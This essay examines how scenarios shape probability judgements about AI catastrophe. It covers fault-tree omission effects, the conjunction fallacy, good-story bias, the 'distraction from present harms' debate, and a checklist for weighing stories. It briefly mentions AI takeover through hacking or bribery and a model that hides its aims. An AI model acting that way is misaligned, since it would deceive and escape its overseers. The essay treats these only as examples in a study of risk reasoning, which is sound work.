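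Suppose a reader assigns a support of 1 to an AI catastrophe and 9 to survival, which gives catastrophe a 10 per cent chance. A writer then divides catastrophe into a takeover, deliberate misuse and a gradual loss of control, and the reader assigns each a support of 0.8. Catastrophe now has a total support of 2.4, and its judged probability rises to 2.4/11.4, or 21 per cent. If another writer describes four ways to survive, each with a support of 4.5, the probability falls to 2.4/20.4, or 12 per cent. Neither writer has given any new evidence about AI, but reading only one of them would change the reader's credence considerably.

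However, Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that spelling out untypical examples of an outcome could make it seem less likely. A pessimist who lists strange ways for an AI to kill people may therefore make the whole idea seem sillier and leave readers less worried than they should be.

### Dangers left off the list

The opposite error is to overlook dangers that nobody has described. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this error with diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. Engineers use such diagrams, called fault trees, to estimate how likely a complicated system is to fail. The full car diagram had six main branches, for the battery, the starter, fuel, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief such as vandalism, plus a seventh for all other problems.

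*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students saw a branching diagram of reasons a car might not start and estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch. Those who saw the full diagram assigned 7.8 per cent to "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram without the starter, ignition and mischief branches. Their figure for "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8 per cent to include the missing branches, but it only doubled. They attributed most of the missing failures to the battery, fuel and engine.

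Slovic and colleagues describe two further results that make this more worrying for anyone assessing a new technology. Professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. Leaving causes out of the diagram also lowered people's estimates of how often cars fail to start overall.

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the whole diagram, or to some branches, had only small effects. This suggests that detail matters less than critics of scenarios may expect. But presenting one branch as two increased its apparent importance. A book with separate chapters on AI takeover by hacking and by bribery might therefore affect readers' judgement more than a book that described either in greater depth.

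People may have given little weight to "all other problems" because they reasonably assumed that an expert's list would leave out only minor ones. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation by varying how credible the story behind the diagram was. They concluded that the main threat to such estimates was which causes people could bring to mind. Knowledge of the subject helps, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that even people who knew more didn't fully allow for missing causes.

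These findings weaken a common reason for dismissing AI risk, which is that scenarios such as the Sable story and *AI 2027* are unconvincing. Catastrophe could also happen in ways nobody has written about, and the mechanics' mistake suggests that people will give those too little weight. However, the researchers could measure how much the students overlooked only because other students had seen the full diagram. Nobody has a full diagram for AI, so nobody can calculate how large "all other problems" should be, and it could be small.

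Experience is an even poorer guide when the danger has never happened. Slovic and colleagues cite research from 1962 on people living on flood plains, who treated the worst flood they could remember as the worst they needed to prepare for. An existential catastrophe from AI would be the first of its kind, so people who reason this way would find it hard to take seriously.

Discussing an unlikely danger can make it seem more likely, even if the discussion was meant to be reassuring. In the 1970s, biologists raised the remote possibility that organisms with recombined DNA might escape from laboratories and cause harm. At first people praised them for being responsible. Then, according to one account that Slovic and colleagues quote, "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received", and people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

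### Pessimists knew about this research

Yudkowsky, a pessimist, has written about these biases for almost two decades, though critics sometimes write as if pessimists had never heard of them. His blog post *Conjunction Fallacy* describes the experiment with the forecasters in Istanbul, and he covered the subject again in a 2008 chapter on cognitive biases and global risks.

In the chapter, Yudkowsky warned that vivid threats can lead people to spend money on the wrong defences. People might pay more for diplomacy to stop China waging war with nanotechnology than for a defence against nanotechnology from any source, although the second would protect them against more dangers. He also applied the conjunction fallacy to reassurance. When someone says that a technology is safe because of five separate facts, the long explanation sounds comforting even if the failure of any one of them could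 lead to extinction.

Bostrom raised a related concern in 2002, which he called good-story bias. He thought people judge which futures are realistic partly from films and novels. Films often show heroes defeating an army of robots but hardly ever show humanity dying out without warning or a fight, because that would be dull to watch. Bostrom suggested giving more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones, and thought this might raise the estimated total probability of existential catastrophe.

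Bostrom argued for this on grounds of plausibility and didn't test it with an experiment. His argument also counts against parts of both endings of *AI 2027*. Drones hunting down the last survivors would suit a film, and so would a whistleblower and a committee vote that save the world just in time. Duller possibilities include a gradual loss of control with no decisive moment, and slower progress that keeps superintelligence decades away.

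Yudkowsky and Soares still put a detailed story in their 2025 book. Since they say it isn't a prediction, they aren't committing the conjunction fallacy, but their readers may still commit it despite the warning. The doctors who made the error about symptoms were surprised and dismayed when Tversky and Kahneman's questionnaire exposed it in a group discussion, which suggests that people can know the rule and still break it without noticing.

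Tversky and Kahneman identified another problem that affects both sides. Scenarios tend to favour a plan's success over its failure, because success can happen through a series of likely steps, while failure can happen in many unlikely ways. Each way of failing may be too unlikely to make a believable story, like the strange events that *AI 2027* mostly left out, even when there is a good chance that at least one will happen.

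Sable's takeover is a plan of this sort, so readers may underestimate how easily it could go wrong. Making AI safe by testing it and correcting each fault is also such a plan, so people who find it convincing may be making the same mistake.

### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that extinction scenarios distract the public from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of privacy. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru have both made this argument, and Thorstad made a similar one in 2024.

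Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the objection with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and leads companies to steer debate towards future risks and politicians to focus on future AI. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts people from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either claim. Investment in AI grew at the same time as talk of extinction, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right. They accept that there may be some trade-offs, for example between removing bias from training data and doing work that matters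 more for preventing extinction. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so they have a stake in the question, but the legislative record is easy to check.

In a 2025 paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, on how news headlines about AI affect public opinion. The headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Those about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but didn't reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants were already much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

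This is good evidence against the claim that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about present harms. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a person can worry about both problems more easily than a legislature can find time for both or a foundation can fund both. Reading a few headlines is also different from being exposed to years of news coverage. Even if the objection were entirely right, it would be a reason to talk less about extinction but would not make extinction less likely.

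The experiment also shows that short messages about catastrophe can affect opinion. But Hoes and Gilardi measured concern among the public, and they used headlines rather than a long scenario with characters and dates. Neither their work nor the older experiments measured how far a story like *AI 2027* raises an AI expert's credence in catastrophe, so critics can't use these studies to say how much of Hubinger's 10 per cent comes from stories. An experiment could test this by giving some experts the scenario and others a plain summary of the same reasoning, then comparing their estimates. The effect might be small, since four months of argument hardly changed either side's views in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

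### How to judge a scenario

The research suggests a few precautions for anyone reading a scenario, whether it ends in catastrophe or safety:

1. Before reading, write down a probability for the outcome, without any story attached.
2. After reading, imagine 1,000 possible futures. Estimate how many contain the outcome and how many of those follow the story's route.
3. List other routes to the same outcome, and leave some room for routes nobody has thought of.
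4. Write a story with the opposite outcome, in as much detail. In 1995, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman reported that explaining a second plausible outcome reduced the bias from explaining the first.
5. Change the original estimate only because of something specific the story taught, such as a fact or a cause that was missing before.

Suppose a reader first estimates that 100 of the 1,000 futures contain an AI catastrophe. After reading *AI 2027*, the reader estimates that 80 contain a takeover like the one in the story, but also thinks such takeovers would make up only a third of catastrophes. Together, those answers imply 240 catastrophes rather than 100, so at least one of the estimates has to change. If the story taught the reader nothing new, the 80 should fall to about 33. If the reader had never considered that an AI might gain power by staying with its developer, the original 100 may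 have been too low.

Another reader believes a reassuring story in which companies find every dangerous fault and fix it in time, and expects it to come true in 950 of the 1,000 futures. Asked how the plan could fail, the reader names six independent ways, such as a model that hides its aims or a company that skips a test, and gives each a 4 per cent chance. The plan then succeeds in only about 783 futures (0.96⁶ of them). To keep the estimate of 950, the reader would have to give each kind of failure a chance below about 0.9 per cent. The other 217 futures needn't all end in catastrophe, because governments might step in or the fault might do only limited harm, but the reader now has to estimate how many would.
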